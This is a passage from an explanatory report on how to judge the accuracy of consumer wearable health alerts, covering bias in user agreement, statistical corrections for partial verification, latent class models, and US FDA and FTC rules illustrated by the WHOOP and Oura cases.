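User ratings of AI health advice have the same problem. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system had written them. The low-accuracy AI answers got slightly higher average ratings than the doctors' answers on every measure, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were also willing to act on the inaccurate advice. High ratings for a health assistant may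 therefore mean only that it writes convincingly.

### When the wearer is the right judge

The strongest argument for measuring user agreement is that an accurate alert doesn't help people who ignore it. Developers need to know whether wearers understand an alert, believe it and act on it, for example by using a blood pressure cuff or seeing a doctor, and comparing alerts with a reference standard can't measure that. Agreement is a sensible measure of acceptance, and a very low rate is a good reason to look for a problem in the detector or the wording.

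What people say about a device's benefits can also be wrong. *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables* (2025) describes people who had worn a sleep ring consistently for a year and said it had improved their sleep and habits, although their recorded sleep had not improved. The paper suggests that they may have wanted the ring to work. A developer who wants to know whether wearers follow up on alerts would learn more by counting how many flagged wearers took a cuff reading than by asking whether the alert was helpful.

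The wearer's report is the best reference standard available for feelings such as stress, tiredness or pain. Springer and Whittaker chose emotion for their study partly because people can compare a system's reading with their own feelings, which they might not be able to do with a medical diagnosis. Wearers are also good judges of events they witnessed. Participants in *MEM-STRESS* noticed when the ring recorded a run as swimming or got the length of a cycle ride wrong. But even for feelings, the report has to come before the alert, as the skin conductance experiment shows.

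However, people apply the same check to conditions they cannot feel. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearing Trust*, interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. Many compared the readings with how their bodies felt. One believed a poor sleep score when tired and largely ignored it otherwise. Others judged quality by price, brand, how often the display updated or how many charts it had. One participant suspected that a device showing only heart rate might be displaying made-up data.

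How a person feels is a reasonable check on a high heart rate reading after exercise. But Meng and colleagues warn that when sensations are delayed, ambiguous or misleading, trusting a reading because "it matches how I feel" can reinforce an error as easily as correct it. They did not test the devices, and older people elsewhere may use different cues, but the reasoning applies to any alert for a condition without clear symptoms.

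User agreement is also misleading for developers who use it to retrain the alert. Someone with an infection but no symptoms will reject a correct alert, so the retrained software will learn not to flag people like them. Agreement will rise, but the alert will get worse at finding the people who had no other way of knowing they were ill.

### Designs that separate agreement from accuracy

The simplest improvement is to ask wearers how they feel before showing the alert. After the software decides whether to flag the wearer, the app asks a neutral question such as "How do you feel this morning?" and shows any alert only after the wearer answers. The sham sleep score experiment used this order for its first report of the day, so the researchers measured how people felt before the score could influence them.

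If an app asks about symptoms only when it is about to send an alert, users will soon learn that the question means bad news. The app therefore has to ask on days without alerts too, which also gives a comparison for the flagged days. In the invented example, 168 of the 1,150 flagged wearers (15%) report symptoms when asked before any alert is sent, as do about 608 of the 8,850 unflagged wearers (7%). Both figures would be about 8% if the alert were useless, and they would be 60% and 5% if it were perfect. The comparison can reveal an alert that is no better than chance, but it does not give the true sensitivity because many reports are wrong.

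van Halem, van Roekel and colleagues (2020), in *Moments that matter*, did something similar with 82 young Dutch adults over five days. A phone asked them about their feelings at random times and also when a sensor detected a rise in skin conductance. Higher skin conductance went with feeling more aroused and energetic, though the effects were small, and it did not predict irritation, anxiety or other negative feelings. If the team had asked only "Are you stressed?" after each rise, some participants would probably have said yes, and the researchers would have had no random moments to compare with those answers.

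A developer can measure how much the message itself changes the answers by withholding or delaying some alerts at random. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* describes a trial in which an app sent sleep feedback with a 50% chance each time, so the researchers could compare what people did with and without it. If the invented alert used this design and asked everyone it flagged about symptoms, 35% of those who saw the alert would say yes, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The 20-point gap would be the effect of reading the message. Withholding a warning about a serious condition may be hard to justify, but a delay of a few minutes while the wearer answers a question should usually be acceptable.

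Another option is to compare the product with a sham version. *Novel active-feedback device improves sleep quality in insomnia disorder* gave 40 people a working sleep device and 40 an inactive one. Those with the working device rated it more useful and were more likely to recommend it, and 16 of them volunteered comments, compared with 3 in the other group. But the inactive device produced no touch sensations, so some users may have guessed which one they had. Sham alerts are easier to disguise because they can look exactly like real ones.

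A developer can send the same alerts to randomly chosen wearers and compare their agreement rate with the rate for real alerts. Only 5% of the people who get a random alert have the condition, the same share as in the whole group.

| Share of healthy wearers who say yes after an alert | Agreement with the invented alert | Agreement with random alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 8% |
| 30% | 35% | 32% |

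An agreement rate of 35% is well above 15% but only about 4 points above what random alerts would get. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference, the developer would need answers to about 2,500 real and 2,500 random alerts, more than twice as many real alerts as the invented product sends in 30 days. If healthy wearers said yes only 5% of the time, about 330 of each would be enough. Random alerts can also worry people or make them feel worse, as the sham sleep scores did, so participants need to agree in advance that some alerts may be false and be told afterwards which ones were.

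## How far can statistics make up for missing clinician labels?

Most developers cannot afford a reference standard for every wearer, but many could afford one for a few hundred, and statistical methods can then make up for much of the missing labelling. How well this works depends mainly on which wearers are checked. Developers usually choose partial verification, checking only the people the product has flagged. This finds cases most cheaply but is the worst way to estimate how many the product misses.

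### What the heart studies measured

Two very large studies of atrial fibrillation alerts used this design. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reported the Apple Heart Study, and *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) reported the Fitbit Heart Study. Both studies enrolled people who said they did not have the condition and monitored them for about four months. Anyone whose device detected an irregular pulse could have a remote consultation and then wear an ECG patch for up to a week.

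| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| People notified | 2,161 (0.5%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Notified people with a usable patch | 450 | 1,057 |
| Of these, atrial fibrillation on the patch | 34% | 32% |
| People with a new alert while wearing the patch who were in atrial fibrillation at the time | 72 of 86 (84%) | 221 of 225 (98%) |
| Patches for people who had not been notified | None | None |

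Only about a fifth of notified people provided usable data. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that 945 people in the Apple study attended the first consultation and 658 of them were sent a patch.

The studies measured two kinds of PPV, which differ widely. About a third of notified people had atrial fibrillation on a patch they put on two to three weeks later. This probably underestimates how many had the condition, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and may not return during a given week. The figures of 84% and 98% are for second alerts, in people who had already had one. As Lubitz and colleagues point out, such people are more likely than others to have the condition, so a first alert in the general population probably has a lower PPV. The 98% also leaves out 16 people whose ECG the cardiologist could not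 interpret. If none of them had atrial fibrillation, the figure would be 92%.

Neither study can estimate sensitivity for its whole population. The Fitbit paper reports a sensitivity of 67.6%, but only among the 340 notified people whose patches showed atrial fibrillation, about 230 of whom had another alert the week they wore the patch. This leaves out people whose atrial fibrillation had never triggered an alert, who matter most to a sensitivity estimate.

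Such figures apply poorly to people outside the patch group, as the paper's specificity shows. In that group, 1.5% of people without atrial fibrillation had a false alert in one week. That rate cannot hold for all participants, because only 1.0% of them had any alert in four months. So specificity among all participants must be about 99% or higher, but sensitivity could be almost anything.

A survey at the end of the Fitbit study is an imperfect substitute for clinician labels. Among those who answered, 454 notified people reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, as did 2,363 people who had never been notified. By these figures, the alert caught 16% of new cases. But roughly 233,000 people without a notification answered the survey, and if one in 200 of them reported a diagnosis by mistake, those errors would account for about half of the 2,363. Some of the others may have developed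 the condition after monitoring ended.

Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, conclude that the sensitivity of smartwatches for atrial fibrillation that needs treatment is unknown. They expect it to be limited because the Apple algorithm sampled one minute of pulse data every two hours, and sampled more often only after it detected an irregular stretch. They estimate that an unbroken episode would have to last at least an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. They advise against using a smartwatch to rule out atrial fibrillation.

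### Checking some of the unflagged people

The remedy is to apply the reference standard to a random sample of people who had no alert. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical alert checks 200 of the 1,150 wearers it flagged and 400 of the 8,850 it didn't.

| Invented alert | Wearers | Checked at random | Found to have the condition | Implied total with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,150 | 200 | 35 (17.5%) | 201 |
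| Unflagged | 8,850 | 400 | 14 (3.5%) | 310 |

Sensitivity is then 201 ÷ (201 + 310), or 39%, which is very close to the true 40%. In general, with *F* flagged and *U* unflagged people, and with *f* and *u* as the shares of each group's checked members who have the condition:

Sensitivity = (*F* × *f*) ÷ (*F* × *f* + *U* × *u*)

This is the correction that Begg and Greenes proposed for partial verification. Without it, a developer who pooled the 600 checked people would find that the alert had flagged 35 of the 49 with the condition and report a misleading sensitivity of 71%. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) works through a real case, a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, of whom only 471 had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Among those 471, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14%.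 After weighting for the 53% of all patients whose scan was positive, the figures are about 82% and 59%.

The corrected estimate is imprecise because it depends on a handful of missed cases. Finding 14 cases in 400 people is compatible with a true rate from 1.9% to 5.8%. The invented alert could therefore have missed about 170 to 510 people, which would put its sensitivity between 28% and 54%, before counting any uncertainty about the flagged group. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented cancer screening study of 500 people in which 40 of the 400 with a normal scan have a biopsy. If two of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 77%, and if one does, it is 87%. They also found a published cervical screening study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no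 missed cases. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

A check that finds no missed cases is still informative if the developer reports how many could remain. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) give an exact upper limit for this situation in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. If the developer of the invented alert checked 400 of the 8,850 unflagged wearers and none had the condition, up to 79 of the 8,850 might still have it. With 200 cases among the flagged wearers, sensitivity could then be as low as 72%.

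Tang and colleagues designed their method for software that searches hospital records and flags few patients. They review every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. This would be inefficient for the invented alert, because 950 of its 1,150 flagged wearers are false alarms. Checking all 1,150 and 400 unflagged wearers would leave a range about 24 points wide. Splitting the same 1,550 checks into 200 flagged and 1,350 unflagged wearers would narrow it to about 18 points.

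They also tested directing more checks to people who are more likely to be missed cases. They used a pilot sample to see whether the misses were concentrated among unflagged patients with higher risk scores, and if so, gave those patients a disproportionate share of the remaining reviews. In simulations, this narrowed the ranges when the misses were concentrated but helped little otherwise. Suppose two-thirds of the invented alert's 300 missed cases were among the 1,850 unflagged wearers closest to the threshold. Dividing 400 checks in the best proportion would then be as precise as about 520 checks spread at random, which is useful but doesn't change the scale of the problem.

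Sensitivity is much harder to estimate precisely when a condition is rare. Suppose Fitbit had sent patches to 1,000 randomly chosen people without a notification, nearly doubling the number it analysed, and five had atrial fibrillation. If a third of all notified people also had it, the estimated sensitivity would be about 40%, with a range from 23% to 68%.

### Volunteers are not a random sample

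The correction assumes that the decision to check someone depends only on whether they were flagged and on other recorded facts, such as age. If unflagged people can choose whether to be checked, those who feel unwell may be more likely to agree. Suppose wearers with the condition are three times as likely as healthy ones to accept a check. The developer of the invented alert would then find the condition in about 9.5% of the unflagged people checked, instead of 3.4%, and would estimate sensitivity at 19%. If people with the condition were a third as likely to accept, perhaps because they feared the result, the estimate would be 66%.

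Checking more volunteers won't help, because each one brings the same bias. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Zhou in which the analyst states how much likelier ill people are to be checked than well people. This ratio is usually unknown, so the analyst tries a range of ratios and reports the resulting range of sensitivities. For the invented alert, ratios from one-third to three would give sensitivities from 19% to 66%, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide a range to be much use. Money is usually better spent on persuading a smaller random sample to take part.

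Another option is to check everyone continuously. Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, gave watches for six months to people who already had an implanted heart monitor. The implant records atrial fibrillation whether or not the watch detects it, so this design can measure sensitivity directly. But all the participants had a history of atrial fibrillation, while the notification is cleared for people without one. The participants' episodes may be longer or more frequent than those of someone with undiagnosed disease.

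### Two imperfect tests and no reference standard

Other methods are designed to work without a reference standard. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both tests to people from two populations with different prevalences of the condition. Statisticians call this a latent class model because it treats having the condition as a hidden category that explains the pattern of test results.

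The method works because the data supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With two tests and two populations, the six unknowns are each test's sensitivity and specificity and each population's prevalence. People in each population fall into four groups (positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither). The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and the two together supply six. With three tests, one population is enough. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* applies this rule to evaluate tests for a tapeworm.

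Suppose the developer uses the invented alert as one test and wearers' reports of illness as the other. As before, 60% of ill wearers and 5% of healthy ones report being ill. The second population is another invented group of 10,000 wearers, perhaps older, of whom 20% have the condition.

| | Flagged and say yes | Flagged only | Say yes only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% have the condition | 168 | 982 | 608 | 8,242 |
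| 20% have the condition | 520 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 7,320 |

The model uses only these counts, with no clinician labels or cuff readings, to recover the alert's sensitivity of 40% and specificity of 90%, the accuracy of the reports and both prevalences.

This approach requires three assumptions. The condition's prevalence must differ between the two populations, each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains the last assumption. If you already know whether someone has the condition, the result of one test should not change what you expect from the other.

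An alert that prompts a report breaks the assumption. In the previous section, reading the alert led 30% of falsely flagged wearers to say they had symptoms, instead of 5%. If the same thing happens in both groups here, the first row of the table becomes 405, 745, 608 and 8,242, and the second becomes 720, 880, 1,080 and 7,320. The model now gives these answers:

| | Truth | Estimate without prompting | Estimate with prompting |
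|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the alert | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Specificity of the alert | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Prevalence in the first group | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| PPV in the first group | 17% | 17% | 59% |

The model attributes agreement between the tests to real illness, so it counts many of the prompted wearers as ill. The estimated sensitivity stays accurate only because the example assumes the alert doesn't change ill wearers' answers. If the alert also prompted them, so that 90% of flagged and 40% of unflagged ill wearers said yes, the estimated sensitivity would be 61%.

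The developer could not tell from the data whether the assumption holds, because six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly either way. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes the same point about three tests in a single population. Adding more tests gives the developer more numbers than unknowns, which makes a check possible, but passing it does not prove that the errors are independent.

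Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that the assumption that tests' errors are independent is "rarely - if ever" thought valid in clinical practice. In their simulations, the model that assumes independence did badly in most cases where the errors were linked. A model that estimates the links did best overall, while a more popular and more restricted model sometimes did worse than the one that ignores them. The flexible model also needs the analyst to supply sensible starting beliefs about the links, so its results depend partly on judgement.

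For wearables, the developer can at least choose tests that fail for different reasons, such as an alert and a report collected before it. Two algorithms that read the same pulse signal are a poor pair because a loose strap can cause errors in both.

### Correcting a proxy with a small labelled sample

If the developer can get even a few hundred reference results, there is a safer way to use a proxy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the proxy over everyone and then corrects the average using a random sample of people who also have a reference result:

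Estimate = average proxy for everyone + average of (reference result − proxy) in the checked sample

In the invented example, 775 of the 10,000 wearers, or 7.75%, say they have the condition. The developer checks 400 randomly chosen wearers and finds that 20 have the condition, while 31 had said yes. The correction is (20 − 31) ÷ 400, or −2.75 percentage points. Adding this to 7.75% gives an estimated prevalence of 5%, the true figure in the example.

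Unlike a latent class model, this method needs no assumption about why the proxy is wrong, because the checked sample measures the average error directly. The estimate is valid however bad the proxy is, but a bad proxy makes it less precise. In this case, the estimate is less precise than one that ignores the proxy.

| Invented example, 400 random checks | Typical error in the estimated prevalence |
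|---|---|
| Checks alone | 1.1 points |
| Self-report, corrected | 1.3 points |
| Self-report, corrected, with the proxy counted at 37% of its value | 1.0 point |
| A better proxy (sensitivity 90%, specificity 99%), corrected | 0.6 points |

The third row uses a later refinement that gives the proxy less weight when it is poor, so it should rarely do harm. Here it adds about as much precision as 100 extra checks would. The better proxy makes 400 checks as precise as about 1,300, so a developer who has such a proxy should use it.

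The same correction can make the estimate of how many cases the alert misses more precise. The developer averages self-reports over all 8,850 unflagged wearers and corrects them using the 400 who had a check. Because the self-reports are weak, the uncertainty about the missed share shrinks by only about 8%, and the sensitivity range of 28% to 54% barely changes. The method adds the most precision when the proxy is already good, and consumer wearables often lack such a proxy.

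### When the labels themselves are uncertain

All of these corrections treat the reference result as the truth. Tang and colleagues explicitly assume that the reviewer of a patient's chart is always right. Even rare errors matter among unflagged people, because nearly all of them are healthy. If the check on the invented alert wrongly recorded 1% of healthy people as having the condition, the estimated sensitivity would fall from 40% to 35%.

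Clinicians disagree much more often than that when the task requires judgement. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an AI agent that sorts readings from patients' home blood pressure cuffs, oximeters and scales into four levels of urgency. Three doctors and three nurse practitioners labelled 500 readings, with three of the six judging each one. The reference was the majority vote, and the team excluded 33 readings without a majority.

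Against that reference, the agent caught 23 of 24 emergencies and 92 of the 104 readings that needed action within a day. In an analysis that left out one clinician at a time, individual clinicians caught 60% of emergencies and the agent 97.5%. The agent could look up patients' records freely, while the clinicians worked from prepared summaries, so we can infer little from the comparison about how well either would do with the other's information. It does show that a single clinician's label would have been an unreliable reference.

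Majority voting helps little when individual clinicians often miss emergencies. If three clinicians each recognise 60% of true emergencies and their mistakes are independent, a majority recognises 65%, compared with 97% if each recognises 90%. Excluding the readings on which clinicians split probably removes the hardest cases, so accuracy on the remaining 467 may overstate how well the agent performs.

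The team, which works for the company that built Sentinel, then asked two doctors to re-examine the 17 readings where the agent had been much more alarmed than the majority. After discussion, the doctors sided with the agent on all 17, which suggests the majority vote missed some serious cases. But re-examining only these readings is another form of partial verification, because it could only improve the agent's record. A fair re-examination would also include a random sample of readings where the agent and the majority agreed that nothing was wrong.

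### Labels from clinical notes

Hospitals already hold many clinicians' judgements in free text. In *Scalable Approach to Consumer Wearable Postmarket Surveillance*, Yoo, Viggiano and colleagues (2024) extracted labels from 56,924 clinical notes at Stanford that mentioned a wearable, to find patients whose device had indicated atrial fibrillation. Billing codes do not record these indications.

The team wrote eight rules for labelling notes, such as a device name followed by a verb and a term for atrial fibrillation. Each rule was usually right when it matched a note but missed most cases, and the best found only 42%. A statistical model that combined the rules found 72%. The team then used the combined labels to train a language model, which learned phrasings the rules did not cover and found 81%, with 85% of its positive labels correct. Training on only 600 notes gave an F1 of 0.48, compared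 with 0.83 for the full set, so thousands of rough labels were more useful than a few hundred.

These scores come from 600 hand-labelled notes. The team picked notes with words such as "alert" or "notify" near the device name, and used the same notes to choose the best version of the language model. The scores may therefore be too high for the full collection. Prediction-powered inference could correct a count of alerts across all 56,924 notes, but it would need hand labels for a random sample.

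The label also records only that a device raised the possibility of atrial fibrillation, not that the patient had it. To check whether patients had the condition, the team looked at later diagnoses in those without an earlier one. Of 1,037 patients with a device alert in their notes, 305 (29%) were later diagnosed, compared with 262 of 16,560 (1.6%) without an alert. The 29% is reassuring because it comes from ordinary care and is close to the share of patches that showed atrial fibrillation in the two heart studies.

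Dividing 305 by the 567 patients diagnosed gives 54%, more than three times the 16% from the Fitbit survey, but neither figure is a sensitivity, the share of all cases that wearables detect. Patients who tell a doctor about an alert get an ECG because of it, while patients without an alert get an ECG only if something else prompts it, so undiagnosed cases are probably more common among patients without alerts. The Stanford figure also combines several kinds of device and includes only patients whose wearable came up in a consultation.

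### Cases that no independent measure has reached

If no unflagged people are checked, almost any sensitivity is consistent with the data. Suppose the developer of the invented alert checked all 1,150 flagged wearers and found 200 cases. Anywhere from none to all of the 8,850 unflagged wearers could be missed cases, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 100% down to 2%.

Outside information can narrow this. Arifin and Yusof describe a method for studies that check nobody with a negative result, and the only outside information it needs is an estimate of prevalence. If health surveys suggest that 5% of people like these wearers have the condition, there should be 500 cases, so the alert missed 300 and its sensitivity is 40%. But if the true prevalence among wearers were 3%, sensitivity would be 67%, and at 8% prevalence it would be 25%. People who buy watches may well be healthier than the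 general population. The method also still depends on labels, because someone had to examine the people in the survey.

Some cases don't show up in any proxy the developer has. Suppose 200 of the 500 ill wearers in the invented example have a silent form of the condition that causes no symptoms and doesn't affect the pulse. The alert flags 10% of them and 5% say they feel ill, the same rates as among healthy wearers. The alert flags 180 of the other 300, so its true sensitivity is still 40%. A latent class model fitted to the alerts and the reports would count the silent cases as healthy and estimate a prevalence of 3% and a sensitivity of 60%. Adding ten million wearers would narrow the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged wearers with a cuff or an ECG patch could find some of the silent cases, because those devices measure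 the condition itself.

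## What may a product say without clinical validation?

Clinical validation means showing that a product's output identifies the stated condition in the people the product is for. It is expensive, partly because someone has to check unflagged wearers as well as flagged ones. Many companies never have to pay for it, because regulators decide whether a product needs it mainly from its intended use, which they judge from its labelling, advertising and functions.

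### How wording changes a product's legal status

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can infer that intent from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as from the company's statements, according to its *Warning Letter* (2025) to the fitness company WHOOP.

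Two products can therefore run the same computation with the same accuracy and differ in legal status. Suppose the invented alert tells its 1,150 flagged wearers "Your readings were unusual this month". If nothing else about the product suggests a medical purpose, it is probably a wellness product. If the message names the condition instead, the same software is a medical device, and the company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it.

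In 2016 Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's general wellness policy also covers low-risk products that may well be devices, but to which the FDA chooses not to apply its device rules. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), an app that tracks sleep and never mentions disease is not a device. An app that links healthy habits to a disease depends on the FDA's discretion, as does wellness hardware such as a ring. The FDA can change its policy without Congress, but not the exclusion.

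### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) defines a general wellness product as one that its maker intends only for general wellness and that presents a low risk to users and other people. It replaced the 2019 version of the policy on 6 January 2026.

Some wellness uses don't refer to disease, such as tracking sleep trends or managing stress. Others connect a healthy habit with a chronic disease. That connection must be widely accepted, and the company has to say that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls.

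The main addition covers products that estimate bodily measurements, such as blood pressure or blood oxygen, using sensors outside the body. The FDA may treat these as wellness products if the company offers the measurements solely for wellness and the product meets six conditions.

| What the product must avoid | A product that would fail |
|---|---|
| Piercing the skin or sitting inside the body | A glucose patch with tiny needles |
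| Technology that may be unsafe without specific controls | A headband that stimulates the brain electrically |
| Being for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease | An alert for atrial fibrillation |
| Replacing a device that the FDA has authorised | A watch sold as a substitute for a blood pressure cuff |
| Prompting or guiding specific clinical action | An app that suggests a change in medication |
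| Values that mimic clinical ones, unless validated | An untested blood pressure estimate |

Only the last condition, analytical validation, is about evidence. This means showing that an algorithm measures the bodily quantity its maker claims it measures. The FDA gives manufacturer testing and peer-reviewed literature as examples, so a company's own unpublished test may be enough. The guidance sets no maximum error, no minimum number of participants and no requirement to test older people or those with high blood pressure. The FDA's separate draft guidance on cuffless blood pressure devices is for products that need FDA clearance.

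A weak test can make a poor estimate look good. With some products, the wearer takes a cuff reading during setup. If the company then tests the product on people whose blood pressure has hardly changed since, a program that only repeated the setup reading would have a small average error.

The FDA's examples are not entirely consistent on this point. A wristband that estimates blood pressure to assess activity and recovery qualifies "provided the product has validated values for blood pressure". The FDA sets the same requirement for an athletes' wearable that displays lactate and haemoglobin, but not for one that monitors hikers' blood oxygen, although the sixth condition presumably applies to that too.

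A product also loses its wellness status if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, claim clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality, or give treatment guidance. Read literally, the ban on naming diseases conflicts with the permission to say that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The FDA probably means to ban only references that interpret the wearer's readings, but developers have to infer this.

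A wellness product may still suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use. The notification must meet four conditions:

- It does not name a disease or medical condition.
- It does not call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- It contains no clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
- It is not part of ongoing alerts or monitoring to manage a disease.

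None of these conditions concerns how often the notification is right. The FDA states that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product "has been shown to be safe and/or effective for its intended use". A company that advertised its wellness status as a sign of FDA approval would therefore mislead its customers.

### Four messages under the guidance

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA looks at the whole product, so no message is safe in every setting. The table assumes that the rest of the product has no medical purpose.

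| Message | Wellness product? | A change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Your resting heart rate is higher than usual for you." | Yes | Adding "you may have flu" |
| "Your readings have been outside your usual range this week. It may help to see a health professional." | Yes, if it meets the four conditions | Calling the readings "abnormal" |
| "Your estimated blood pressure last night was 138/88." | Yes, if the company has validated the estimates | Adding "this is in the range for hypertension" |
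| "You may have sleep apnoea." | No | Removing the name might not be enough |

The first message is only about the wearer's own baseline. The second is almost impossible to prove wrong, because the company could reply that it never said the wearer was ill. If the invented alert used the second message, 950 people without the condition would read that a professional may be able to help, and some would book an appointment.

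In the third message, the product may show a number but not the threshold needed to interpret it. A wearer who sees 138/88 can still look up the threshold for hypertension online in seconds and make the diagnosis themselves, using an estimate that may not have been independently checked.

The fourth message names a disease, so adding "this is not a diagnosis" would not help. The company could write "Your breathing was disturbed last night" instead. But if the software looks only for the pattern of sleep apnoea, or if the advertising mentions sleep apnoea, the FDA could still conclude that the product is meant to detect the disease.

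### The WHOOP case

In 2025, the fitness-band maker WHOOP offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After one calibration with a cuff, it estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports WHOOP's claim that it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings.

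The FDA sent WHOOP its warning letter on 14 July 2025, after two meetings in May. It argued mainly that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device whatever WHOOP said about it. It also cited a gauge that showed the target range in green, yellow and orange, and WHOOP's description of its insights as "medical-grade". The FDA had evidence that some people used the feature to monitor their hypertension, which suggested that the disclaimers weren't working.

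WHOOP had argued to the FDA that the 2016 law excluded the feature because it was for wellness. The FDA disagreed, and said the feature would not qualify under the wellness policy either, because estimating blood pressure is not low risk. Someone with hypertension who gets falsely low readings may believe their blood pressure is normal. If a doctor then measures a high value, the patient or the doctor may blame nerves about the appointment, and treatment may come late or not at all.

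*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (Bloomberg Law, August 2025) reported that WHOOP refused to switch the feature off. The FDA then reversed its position on both points in its January 2026 guidance. The guidance includes an example that closely resembles WHOOP's product, a wristband that estimates blood pressure from an optical sensor. The FDA now calls such a product low risk if its values are validated.

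The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In *Closeout Letter*, Krueger (2026) told WHOOP that the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature, citing changes to the product and its labelling and the new guidance. A WHOOP spokesperson described the changes as "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. The FDA's decision does not cover later changes or other products.

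If that description is right, the FDA tolerates in 2026 the same estimates it thought dangerous in 2025. Krueger's letter does not mention their accuracy. The FDA may have looked at WHOOP's validation data, but the closure is no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### What still binds a product the FDA does not review

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the US, requires companies to have evidence for health claims before they make them. Its current guidance covers health apps and diagnostic tests as well as foods and supplements, according to National Law Review. According to *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, qualified experts must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". The research must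 also be strong enough to support the claim when considered with all other relevant evidence.

The FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials for claims about health benefits, but courts have not always agreed. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* describes a case in which the court sided with the drug company Bayer and found that requiring such a trial conflicted with the long-standing meaning of the evidence standard. A randomised trial would suit a claim that a ring improves sleep, but a claim that an alert detects an illness needs a comparison with a reference standard.

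Most substitutes for clinician labels would support only narrow claims under this standard. A company whose alert flags 90% of inserted changes could truthfully advertise that result, but not claim that the alert "detects 90% of cases". The claim "most users agree with their alerts" may be true even if the alerts are no better than chance.

The FTC also holds companies responsible for what an advertisement implies. King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* describes the FTC's example of an advertisement for nasal strips that reduce snoring. Snoring is a main symptom of sleep apnoea, so the advertisement could mislead people unless it makes clear that the strips do not treat sleep apnoea. A company that replaced "sleep apnoea" with "disturbed breathing" might therefore satisfy the FDA but still need either evidence about sleep apnoea or a clear statement that the product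 does not detect it.

Customers can also sue. On 20 August 2026 Madison Surber, who had paid about $514 for an Oura ring, filed a proposed class action in California over the company's claims about sleep stages. The complaint, Clarkson Law Firm's *Surber v. Oura Inc* (2026), alleges that Oura advertised 79% and later 95% accuracy compared with a sleep laboratory. Laboratories identify sleep stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, none of which the ring measures. The complaint cites a study of 45 patients in which the ring got the stage right 53% of the time and overestimated REM (dreaming) sleep by about 32 minutes. Surber wants refunds for buyers and a court order to stop the advertising.

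Oura disputes the allegations. In MedCity News' *Why Oura’s Sleep-Tracking Lawsuit Is Really About Trust* (2026), a spokesperson said that sleep stages cause measurable changes in heart rate, movement, breathing and temperature, and that independent, peer-reviewed studies had compared the algorithm favourably with laboratory recordings. The spokesperson also said that the ring is not a medical device or a substitute for a sleep study.

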